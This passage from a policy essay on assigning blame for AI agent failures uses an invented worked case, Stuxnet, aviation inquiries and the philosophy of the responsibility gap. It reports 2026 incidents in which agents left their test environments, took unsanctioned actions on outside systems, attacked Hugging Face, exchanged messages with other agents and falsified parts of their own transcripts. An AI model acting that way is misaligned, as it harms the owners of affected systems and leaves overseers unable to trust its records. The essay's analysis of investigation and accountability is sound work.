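Suppose investigators in the worked case suspect that the fine-tuning and the administrator credentials contributed to the behaviour. They build four versions of the agent and measure how often each takes an action outside its assigned list. All the rates are invented, though the 0.4% matches the laboratory's two stray runs in 500.

| Version of the agent | Runs with an out-of-scope action |
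|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.4% |
| Wide credentials alone | 2% |
| Both changes | 9% |

Fine-tuning and wide credentials together raise the rate by 8.9 percentage points. How much of this increase is attributed to fine-tuning depends on which change is made first. Fine-tuning raises the rate by only 0.3 points when added to the original agent, but by 7 points when added to an agent that already has wide credentials.

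The *Shapley value* deals with this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation.

| Order | Points from fine-tuning | Points from credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning first | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 9 − 0.4 = 8.6 |
| Credentials first | 9 − 2 = 7 | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 |
| Average | 3.65 | 5.25 |

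The averages add up to 8.9 points, so the method attributes the whole rise to the two changes. But most of the rise depends on their combination. Separately, the changes would add 0.3 and 1.9 points, or 2.2 in all. The other 6.7 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley value assigns half of them to each change. That equal split is a convention, and another could be just as defensible.

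The result also depends on the starting point. The laboratory might argue that the agency knowingly accepted the fine-tuned model, so the comparison should begin at 0.4%. The credentials would then account for the entire remaining rise of 8.6 points. Adding another suspected cause, such as the lack of a block on copying records to outside servers, could change the shares again. Each party has a reason to prefer the comparison that makes its own part look small.

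A simpler calculation may be more useful for preventing another failure. Removing only the fine-tuning would cut the rate from 9% to 2%, a fall of about 78%. Removing only the wide credentials would cut it to 0.4%, a fall of about 96%. The two falls add up to more than 100% because most of the out-of-scope actions need both changes, so removing either one prevents them. The larger fall from removing the wide credentials is a strong argument for narrowing them first.

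None of these figures measures fault. The integrator might have known about the stray runs when it installed the credentials, or the agency might have withheld the warning from the integrator. The credentials would contribute 5.25 points in both cases, but the integrator would deserve much more blame if it had known. The calculation also cannot divide the 3.65 points for fine-tuning between the agency that requested it and the laboratory that carried it out. That split depends on what each knew and could have done instead.

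Even measuring how much each factor contributed to the behaviour could be difficult. Investigators would need the original model, the adapted one, the instructions, the tools and a realistic copy of the network as it was at the time. They could not substitute a newer version of the model, because it might show the behaviour at a different rate. If the laboratory had deleted the original model, or the agency had rebuilt its network without saving the old configuration, investigators could no longer measure the contributions reliably.

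Investigators would also need a great many runs. If the original agent takes an out-of-scope action in 0.1% of runs, there is a 61% chance that 500 runs would show none. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 0.1% and one of 0.4%, by the usual statistical standard, they would need between 4,000 and 5,000 runs of each version. Testing every combination of two changes takes four versions of the agent, and testing every combination of eight takes 256. Investigators would therefore have to narrow the list of possible causes before they began, and might leave out the one that mattered.

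### Stuxnet and the disputed modification

Partners can disagree about the cause of a failure even when people wrote every line of the software. Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to sabotage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. In 2010 it spread far beyond the plant, exposing the secret operation.

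In a 2012 radio interview that Michigan Public published, David Sanger, the New York Times reporter who described the operation, explained how the worm spread. An Iranian engineer connected his computer to a centrifuge and picked up the worm. When he later went online, the worm began copying itself around the world because it failed to detect that it had left the plant. Sanger and his colleagues had at first assumed that intelligence officials released the worm on the internet, hoping it would get into the plant.

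President Obama's advisers could not tell him with confidence who had made this possible. According to Sanger's account, quoted in emptywheel's *StuxNet*, one of them said, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis", and added that the advisers did not know whether the Americans had taken part. Vice President Joe Biden blamed the Israelis and said they had gone too far. ProPublica summarised the same reporting and concluded that it was unclear who was responsible for the programming error.

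The change may have been deliberate. The commentator at emptywheel, a national-security blog, argues that the quotations show Biden and the adviser suspected it was. The evidence is thin, since it comes from American officials who had a reason to blame their partner. But if their account is right, a government that had helped build the software did not know who had changed it, whether its own staff were involved, or whether the change was intentional.

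Investigators could have resolved much of this with a shared record of every change and the name of the person who approved it. The agency, the laboratory and the integrator in the worked case should keep such a record for the model, instructions and credentials. Programmers investigating Stuxnet could have used one to find the change, then read the code to see how it let the worm spread. A record would also help investigators choose which versions of a trained model to compare, but they would still need the thousands of reruns to find out which change had made the agent stray.

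## How failures are reported and investigated

A complete record of changes helps only if someone reports the failure and investigators can see the record. In the 2026 incidents, the company whose agents caused the problem usually knew the most about it and had considerable influence over who else found out.

### What investigators need

After an AI agent does harm, investigators need the logs of what it did, the exact version of the model it ran on, and staff who are free to talk. The investigators also need to be independent of the people whose decisions they are examining. Official secrecy and trade secrecy can each obstruct an investigation.

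| Need | How classification obstructs it | How trade secrecy obstructs it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved logs | Only people with a security clearance may read them, which can exclude the laboratory's own experts | The laboratory may withhold or paraphrase the model's written reasoning |
| The exact model version | Nobody may take the copy on a secret network elsewhere for testing | The laboratory will not hand its model weights to outsiders |
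| Access to staff | Officials may not discuss a secret programme without permission | Engineers have signed confidentiality agreements |
| Independence | The agency decides whom to clear | The laboratory sets the terms of access |

According to The Decoder, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has said that an independent investigation should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another. Investigators should then look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner. For an agent on an agency's network, the agency's logs might be enough for the narrower inquiry, but finding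 the root cause would require the developer's involvement.

Staff often know things that no log contains, such as who read a warning and decided to ignore it. Congress has considered two measures that would make it safer for them to speak. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' employees from retaliation, even when a federal employee orders it (Congressional Record, 2026). This matters where an agency could pressure a laboratory to punish an engineer. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a rule for people in secret programmes who want to approach the intelligence committees. Inspectors general would have seven days to give them security guidance, so that they could speak without accidentally breaking secrecy rules.

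### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented AI incident of the year, though no agency had commissioned the agents involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the agents were running internal cyber-security evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company never intended to release.

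The agent behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

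The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and published its first account the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

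Hugging Face could then publish its own technical findings, as Fortune (2026) reported that month, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI alone. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A security agency whose secret network had suffered the same attack could not have published comparable findings, and its account of the damage would have been much harder to check.

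OpenAI corrected its description of the incident several times. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes are acceptable if they are dated, and that changing a claim silently would be the failure. He is right, because the people affected need an early warning more than a perfect one, and a company that must be certain before it says anything will say nothing for weeks.

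### An outside inquiry on the laboratory's terms

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

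The investigators had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name.

Even so, the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. An agency should therefore keep its logs where the agent cannot alter them, and compare them with records from other machines.

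The inquiry was more thorough than independent. METR was not paid, although it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything not already public. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, for commercial reasons. METR said it knew of no unexplained redaction that was important to its conclusions. It stood by its findings, but admitted some worry that a harsh report might discourage laboratories from inviting outsiders in again, and said this worry had affected its judgement in drafting and editing.

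The limits on scope had a larger effect than the redactions. The investigators could not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They produced a good account of what the agents did, but could not assess why the company had let the warning signs pass. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) bases its criticism on OpenAI's own 37-page report, and OpenAI deserves credit for including such material. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. But METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

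An agency could limit an inquiry in the same way without hiding any documents. If investigators in the worked case could look only at the period after the agent went into service, they would miss the request for fewer refusals and the warning about the two stray runs. They might blame the integrator's credentials and never learn what the agency had known.

The government could avoid this by deciding who investigates. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a House bill that would let a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess AI companies, including how the companies respond to risks they detect. A licence would help only if it came with a right to see the evidence. It would also help less with failures in a secret programme, where the government is one of the parties under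 investigation.

### Governments that heard late

The Australian government learned of the intrusion into its Medicare statistics portal much later than Hugging Face learned of its own. An OpenAI agent got into the portal on 18 June. OpenAI noticed 54 days later, which would be 11 August, and told the government 30 days after that, on 10 September. A hearing followed on 6 October.

The two delays call for different remedies. Better monitoring might have shortened the first, but a legal deadline for reporting could not have, because nobody can report what they have not noticed. A deadline could have shortened the second. OpenAI may have spent some of those 30 days finding out what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short notice first and the details later. The portal's owner could then have preserved its own logs and looked for damage.

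The access to US government websites that OpenAI disclosed in September also occurred during the laboratory's own runs. But OpenAI was by then a Pentagon contractor, so the US government was both its customer and the owner of the sites. Such a customer has good reason to want to know before the public does. An agent that strays onto a government website during a test might do something similar on a government network, and the agency may need to narrow the agent's permissions immediately.

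### Tests that a state body ran

In July 2026, Britain's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its own tests, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). AISI, a state body, had set the test conditions rather than the laboratory.

AISI did not train the model, but an evaluator that runs an agent with a live connection is also its operator. It should answer for the agent's instructions, permissions and supervision, as an agency would. The laboratory should still answer for any tendency it trained into the model. An evaluator has a good defence if it needed realistic conditions to discover a danger, but the owners of outside systems had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

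AISI's disclosure is useful because it includes the total number of runs. Ten bad runs would be alarming out of 20 but might be hard to reproduce out of 10,000. But the figures are AISI's account of its own tests. An outside reviewer would want to know who approved the live connection, how quickly staff noticed each action, whether they told the owners of any affected systems, and what they changed before testing again. The METR and Redwood inquiry covered only the Hugging Face attack, so a reviewer could not use it to answer these questions. According to Dubach, OpenAI has described incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, as separate from that attack.

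### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September to make reporting a condition of selling AI to the Pentagon. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill covers companies that hold or seek $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years or use a model from a company that did. It could therefore cover integrators as well as laboratories.

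A contractor would have to recertify its disclosures every 90 days. It would also have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. After receiving that report, the defense secretary would have seven days to inform the armed services committees. Vincent reports that the contractor would have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying behavior by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue is material.

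The notification rules grew out of the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Gillibrand introduced in June. The bill has the same two deadlines and lists "unauthorized autonomous action" among the conduct to report. It would also require the Pentagon to have logs good enough for an investigation and a named human decision-maker before using AI for certain high-consequence purposes, including cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's own systems.

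The Senate sent the Banks–Gillibrand bill to its Armed Services Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Gillibrand will be in the majority, which may help the bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Senator Jack Reed will chair the committee.

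The annual defence bill could make some of these ideas law sooner. The House version would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This would fill a gap by covering the department's own use of AI as well as what its suppliers know. But the Senate had stalled on its own version by the summer, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain.

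### Objections to mandatory reporting

Opponents of AI legislation have mostly objected to broader measures. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown, WLRN reported. The Banks–Gillibrand bill is easier to defend against these objections because it sets terms for only one customer and leaves companies free to sell elsewhere.

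A more serious objection is that voluntary cooperation might produce better information. In June, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed a milder measure, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which offers contractors optional guidance on insider threats and does not require them to report incidents. METR's worry about discouraging laboratories gives this approach some support, because a company that expects punishment may investigate less and write less down. But the 30-day wait in the Medicare case happened without any such deadline from the Pentagon. A sensible compromise would be to punish late reporting more severely than the incident itself.

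The word "material" could also delay reports. If the seven days start only when a contractor decides that an issue is material, a slow internal review pushes back the deadline. Gillibrand's June bill has a better test, under which the deadline runs from when a contractor discovers behaviour that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. If the threshold is too low, however, officials could easily miss the dangerous actions among notices about every odd one, since laboratories run tens of thousands of agents at a time. The June bill would therefore require the Pentagon to publish examples of what to report.

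A record of weaknesses in the leading models would be valuable to a foreign spy. The June bill would protect trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities, but those protections could keep useful evidence from people an AI agent has harmed.

### What the deadlines would have changed

The Medicare dates are a fair test of the bill, even though it did not exist at the time. The table assumes that OpenAI was a covered contractor, discovered the intrusion on 11 August and immediately recognised it as reportable.

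| Event or deadline | Date in 2026 | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the intrusion | 11 August | 54 |
| 72-hour deadline | 14 August | 57 |
| Seven-day deadline | 18 August | 61 |
| OpenAI tells the Australian government | 10 September | 84 |
| Hearing | 6 October | 110 |

The seven-day limit seems more likely to apply, since an intrusion into a foreign health insurer's statistics might not count as an acute risk to US national security. The Pentagon would then have heard 23 days before the Australian government actually did. But the bill's reports go to the Pentagon, and the published summaries describe no requirement to tell Australia, so the owner of the affected system, who had the most urgent need to know, could have waited just as long.

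A rival House bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, whether or not they worked for the Pentagon. The department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the gravest incidents, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill would cover more companies, but it too is limited mainly to informing the US government.

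In the worked case, the Banks–Gillibrand bill would have added little before the agent went into service, because the laboratory had already told the agency about the two stray runs. A formal report might have brought the warning to more senior officials, which would have helped if project staff were inclined to bury it.

The main difficulty after the harm would be that the laboratory might not know about it. The agent was running on the agency's network, where only the agency could see the logs, and a contractor's reporting deadline starts when the contractor itself discovers the incident. Gillibrand's June bill partly addresses this by requiring the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees of incidents it discovers itself. But the bill covers worrying behaviour only if the contractor has not already disclosed it to the department. The laboratory could argue that it had disclosed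 the agent's tendency to stray, so a far more damaging instance needed no new report. Congress should close that gap by making every incident that causes harm reportable, even if the contractor had already disclosed the behaviour.

Both Senate bills apply to the Pentagon, so they would cover an agent commissioned by the NSA but not one that belonged to the CIA. Neither the domestic company that lost $40 million nor the company in the allied country would receive a notice. The reports in the June bill must assess the effect on the department's missions and systems, but need not assess damage to outsiders.

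### Two inquiries after an aircraft crash

The US military has long investigated failures that involve secret equipment, private manufacturers and its own mistakes. After a serious aircraft accident, the Air Force usually holds two separate inquiries. A safety board looks for the cause so that it can prevent another accident. It can promise witnesses, including the manufacturer's engineers, that nobody will use their statements to discipline or sue them. An accident board then writes a public report and gathers evidence that commanders can use in disciplinary decisions and either side can use in a lawsuit.

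The safety board gives the accident board the factual evidence, such as flight data and photographs of the wreckage, but withholds the confidential statements and its own deliberations. The Supreme Court upheld this secrecy in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). A pilot severely injured during an ejection was suing the makers of the equipment, who wanted the statements witnesses had given to the safety board. The Court reasoned that without confidentiality, people would be less willing to admit mistakes, and the Air Force would learn less about how to prevent the next crash.

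This separation would suit AI failures. An engineer at the laboratory who suspected that the fine-tuning made the agent more likely to stray might tell a safety board, but would hesitate to say so in a document that could cost the company $40 million. The agency's approving official might admit to the board that nobody had read the warning properly. Both admissions would help other agencies that use the same model, and the board could send those agencies its findings without waiting for a decision about blame.

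However, confidentiality would hinder the second inquiry more than it does in aviation. The accident board can often work out the cause from wreckage and flight recorders, without the confidential statements. With a trained model, much of the evidence is in private training records, and perhaps only a few employees know which ones matter. Keeping their statements confidential could leave the second inquiry with no explanation of the failure. The rules should therefore protect people's statements but require the laboratory and the agency to give both inquiries the original records, the logs and a working copy of the model.

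Investigators of AI failures have one advantage: they can replay the event if they have the right to use both the agency's logs and the laboratory's model. But an agent's intrusion can go unnoticed for weeks, whereas an air force notices when it loses an aircraft, so the aviation approach works for AI only alongside a duty to monitor and report.

The Air Force's arrangement is weakest on independence, since the same service appoints both boards. That may be tolerable when the dead and injured belong to the service, although the inquiries into the Patriot shootings explained what happened and still left nobody answerable for a known risk. It is much less acceptable when an agency's AI agent has damaged an unconnected company or a business in another country. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil aviation accidents, is a better model. It is separate from the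 regulator and the airlines, and it lets manufacturers contribute expertise while it keeps control of the inquiry. A board for AI failures would need the same control, as well as investigators with the clearances to work inside a secret programme.

In the worked case, the accident board would want the laboratory's warning, the agency's approval file and the record of who chose the administrator credentials. These ordinary documents existed before the agent did any harm, so a promise of confidentiality to witnesses would not justify withholding them from the injured parties. To keep them secret, the agency would have to rely on classification, and an independent board could judge whether national security required it.

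## Whether anyone can be blamed for what nobody foresaw

An inquiry could establish what each person in the worked case did if it obtained the laboratory's warning, the approval file and the record of who chose the credentials. It might still be unclear whether anyone involved deserved blame, because nobody wanted the agent to leak records or disrupt other people's systems, and nobody predicted that it would.

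### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer describes what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

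Matthias thinks this arrangement fails when a machine learns, because the manufacturer can no longer describe in advance what the machine will do. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the system learned the behaviour after it was sold.

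Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not predict or control the attack, its commander never ordered it, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
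2. Some harmful actions of learning machines are beyond anyone's control and foresight.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the harm that those actions cause.

Sparrow adds that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias believes society cannot do without learning machines, so he wants another moral and legal approach to the harm.

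The first premise is plausible for blame but not for compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although someone can be liable without being to blame. He acknowledges that society already covers the cost of some blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Even if nobody deserved blame in the worked case, somebody could still owe the company its $40 million.

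The second premise is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 4)*, suggests that such learning could legally count as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that frees the designer from liability. But the agent in the worked case may have finished its training before delivery. If so, the laboratory could have run the delivered version thousands of times and counted how often it strayed.

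People can also control a machine they can't predict by limiting what it can reach. Matthias would reply that such limits may defeat the machine's purpose, since people use learning machines for tasks that are too fast or complicated to supervise. That is a fair point about an agent that needs to read much of a network to find intruders, but it does not explain why the agent needed to be able to copy records to outside servers.

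### Foreseeing a kind of failure

Officials can deserve blame for an act even if they did not foresee exactly what would happen. Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should anticipate them and take reasonable precautions. In the worked case, nobody could have known which server the agent would copy records to, but the laboratory had already seen the agent act on machines outside its list.

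The problem with this reply is that anything is foreseeable if described broadly enough. All software sometimes malfunctions, and if knowing that were enough, all computer users would be to blame for whatever their computers did. Matthias also rejects statistical knowledge as an answer. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will avoid an error. He dismisses statistics too quickly, because people often deserve blame for ignoring a probability. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and hits a car is to blame, even though he didn't know it was coming.

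The worry about broad descriptions is more serious. A reasonable test is whether the known kind of failure suggested a precaution that would have prevented the harm. "The model may misbehave" is too broad to suggest one, but two stray runs in 500 suggested blocking access to unlisted machines, which would probably have stopped both the leak and the disruption.

An official could have expected the agent to stray without expecting harm as serious as a $40 million loss or an injury on a military base. Thompson accepts that an organisational failure often does more damage than its members can fairly be blamed for. The official should therefore be blamed for ignoring the warning, in proportion to the danger it suggested, and not as if they had chosen the full result.

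### Tracing the fault to the decision to deploy

A drunk driver can be blamed for a crash even though he may have had no real control of the car at the time, because he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this reasoning *tracing*. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to the armed forces. He argues that a person will almost always be responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows. Sparrow partly agrees, holding that if a manufacturer discloses that its weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle take on the responsibility.

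But Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair as weapons choose more for themselves, because a commander's order then determines less of what happens. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully and too immature to be responsible for what they do. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from the same comparison. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is only nearly competent to use it, just as it is to hand a learner driver the car keys and stay at home.

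This is convincing when the decision to deploy was careless. Suppose instead that two agencies test the same AI agent for months, give it narrow credentials and obtain independent approval. One agency's copy runs for years without trouble, while the other's finds a flaw in its restrictions that nobody knew about and shuts down a hospital. Officials at both agencies made the same decision on the same evidence, so blaming only the second group would punish them for bad luck. It might also teach officials to refuse useful systems, or to get somebody else to approve them.

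Simpson and Müller address this question with what they call a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability a system ought to have. The level depends on the system's value, the cost of making it safer, and who bears the risk. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame for the collapse. Nobody is to blame if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a bridge that met a proper standard. A company may be right to sell a useful malaria drug that rarely causes hallucinations, and still owe compensation to a patient who has them.

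They therefore accept that a gap in blame exists, but only for failures that remain after people have taken enough care. For autonomous weapons, they require that civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. An agency that used a network agent could apply the same conditions by comparing the agent with human analysts, counting both the damage each might do to outsiders and the intruders each might miss.

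Simpson and Müller make public authorities responsible for setting the standard. If the system is secret, however, the authority might be the agency itself, which would then decide how much risk to impose on people who do not know the system exists. The agency's judgement that the risk was reasonable should count for less than a regulator's.

### Many hands

Sometimes nobody can say who made the careless decision. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. One person at the agency might ask for fewer refusals, another might file away the laboratory's warning, and a third might approve the credentials, each assuming that somebody else was considering these decisions together.

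An alternative is to blame the institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains that collective responsibility does not attach blame to separate individuals. This suits an agency whose rules send test results to one office and requests for credentials to another. Each employee may have followed the rules, but the agency should have required someone to compare the two.

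Taylor argues in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that existing theories of collective responsibility either do not apply to AI or would leave many of the problems of having nobody to blame. The worked case shows why he could be right. The agency, the laboratory and the integrator have contracts with one another but do not decide anything as a single body. One could blame the agency alone, but any fine would come from public money, and the officials involved might lose nothing. Thompson adds that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

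The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, deliberately blamed no individual. One of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Its report described unshared information and operations that were never launched. Thompson argues that reformers could not tell from the report which posts had failed and needed to change.

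Thompson proposes identifying individual mistakes as far as possible, then giving named people the job of finding and correcting faults in the organisation. If they neglect that job and the organisation fails again, they can be blamed even though many others contributed. This would help after a second failure, but victims of the first could blame people only for the individual mistakes the inquiry could prove.

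*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, proposes a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for what an autonomous machine does. Hegseth's acceptance of "imperfect alignment" came close to this, though he named no consequences for himself. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether a person can take on responsibility merely by declaring it. A declaration can create a duty to explain what happened, or to resign, but it is harder to see how it could make someone guilty of an act they could not have prevented. In practice, Thompson observes, a political leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and the search for others who are responsible often stops.

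### The nearest person and the machine

When many people share control, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A human operator takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a headline. The operators had shut off emergency pumps, but they had no direct reading of an important cooling-water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters.

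Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft they monitored more than they flew by hand. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft.

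These operators made real mistakes, so they were not only scapegoats, but it is unfair to blame them alone. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver may have been looking down, but Uber had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking while its own software was driving. In the worked case, the analyst on duty could be in the same position, watching an agent that other people had made less cautious. The analyst would deserve some blame if they ignored an alarm and had a way to stop the agent, but almost none if the agency had given them neither an alarm nor a way to stop it.

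People can also make the opposite mistake and blame the machine. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and a New York Times headline attributed them to a "Computer Mistake". That was fair to the technicians, since the fault was in the software, but it left out the people who had written and sold it. Saying "the AI did it" similarly describes the last step and omits the decision to deploy. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) says there are "no killer robots, just us". This goes too far as a claim about blame, since even careful people can have bad luck. But it is good advice for investigators, who should ask who gave the agent the means to take each harmful step.

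### When the sponsor is a security agency

An emergency changes which risks are reasonable for a security agency to take. If intruders had already reached a network that ran air defences, it might be right to use an agent with a known fault, even if the result was bad. But urgency excuses people only for omitting precautions they had no time to take, so it excuses the Patriot crew of 2003 more readily than the people who had chosen the computer's classification criteria. Nothing in the worked case suggests that an attack was under way when the agency accepted its agent.

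An agency also influences what the public learns, which makes both kinds of misplaced blame more likely. It could name a contractor's employee and classify the approval file, or announce a software fault and say no more. Elish finds that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a well-publicised accident. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. If an agency controls the first account and most of the later evidence, an unfair account could last for years. Outsiders should be sceptical when an agency blames somebody else, at least until an independent investigator has seen the approval file.

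The agency may be the main victim of the failure and still be to blame for it. Its losses are good evidence that it did not intend the harm, but the charge against it is carelessness, and careless people often hurt themselves. A driver who breaks his leg in a crash he caused owes the pedestrian he injured just as much. His injury may be a reason to punish him less, but that reason is weak for an institution, because the official who approved the agent may have lost nothing, while the leaked records could contain personal details of people who had no say. If the laboratory had hidden the fault, the agency would be substantially less to blame because it was deceived, whether or not it suffered any damage.

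### Holding the AI system itself accountable

Some writers reject the third premise, that the machine cannot be responsible. *Group agency and artificial intelligence* tentatively argues that AI systems, like corporations, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful, and set aside the question of what AI systems really are. An AI agent could then face legal sanctions without having a vote, and without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious.

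Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owner does not appear. A court might similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. They mainly have in mind agents whose owners are missing or unknown, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

Sparrow objects that seizing or switching off a machine would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that would oblige us to make amends if it proved innocent. *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* argues that machines are generally excused because their designers determine the beliefs and desires behind their choices, much as a manipulator might determine a person's. It allows that future machines might have enough freedom to no longer be excused. Leibo and colleagues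 can avoid both objections because they want a defendant that a court can sanction and do not claim that it deserves to suffer.

Critics' more practical worry is that holding a machine responsible would shield the people behind it. Seizing a ship works because the ship is valuable and its owner usually wants it back. The agent in the worked case has no money, and the agency could replace it with another copy. A judgment against the agent would give the injured company nothing, while the officials and contractors could say the court had already found the culprit. If courts ever allow claims against AI systems, they should allow them only in addition to claims against people and organisations. Such a claim might be useful against an agent with no owner, but the owner and operator of this one are known.

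### Blame in the worked case

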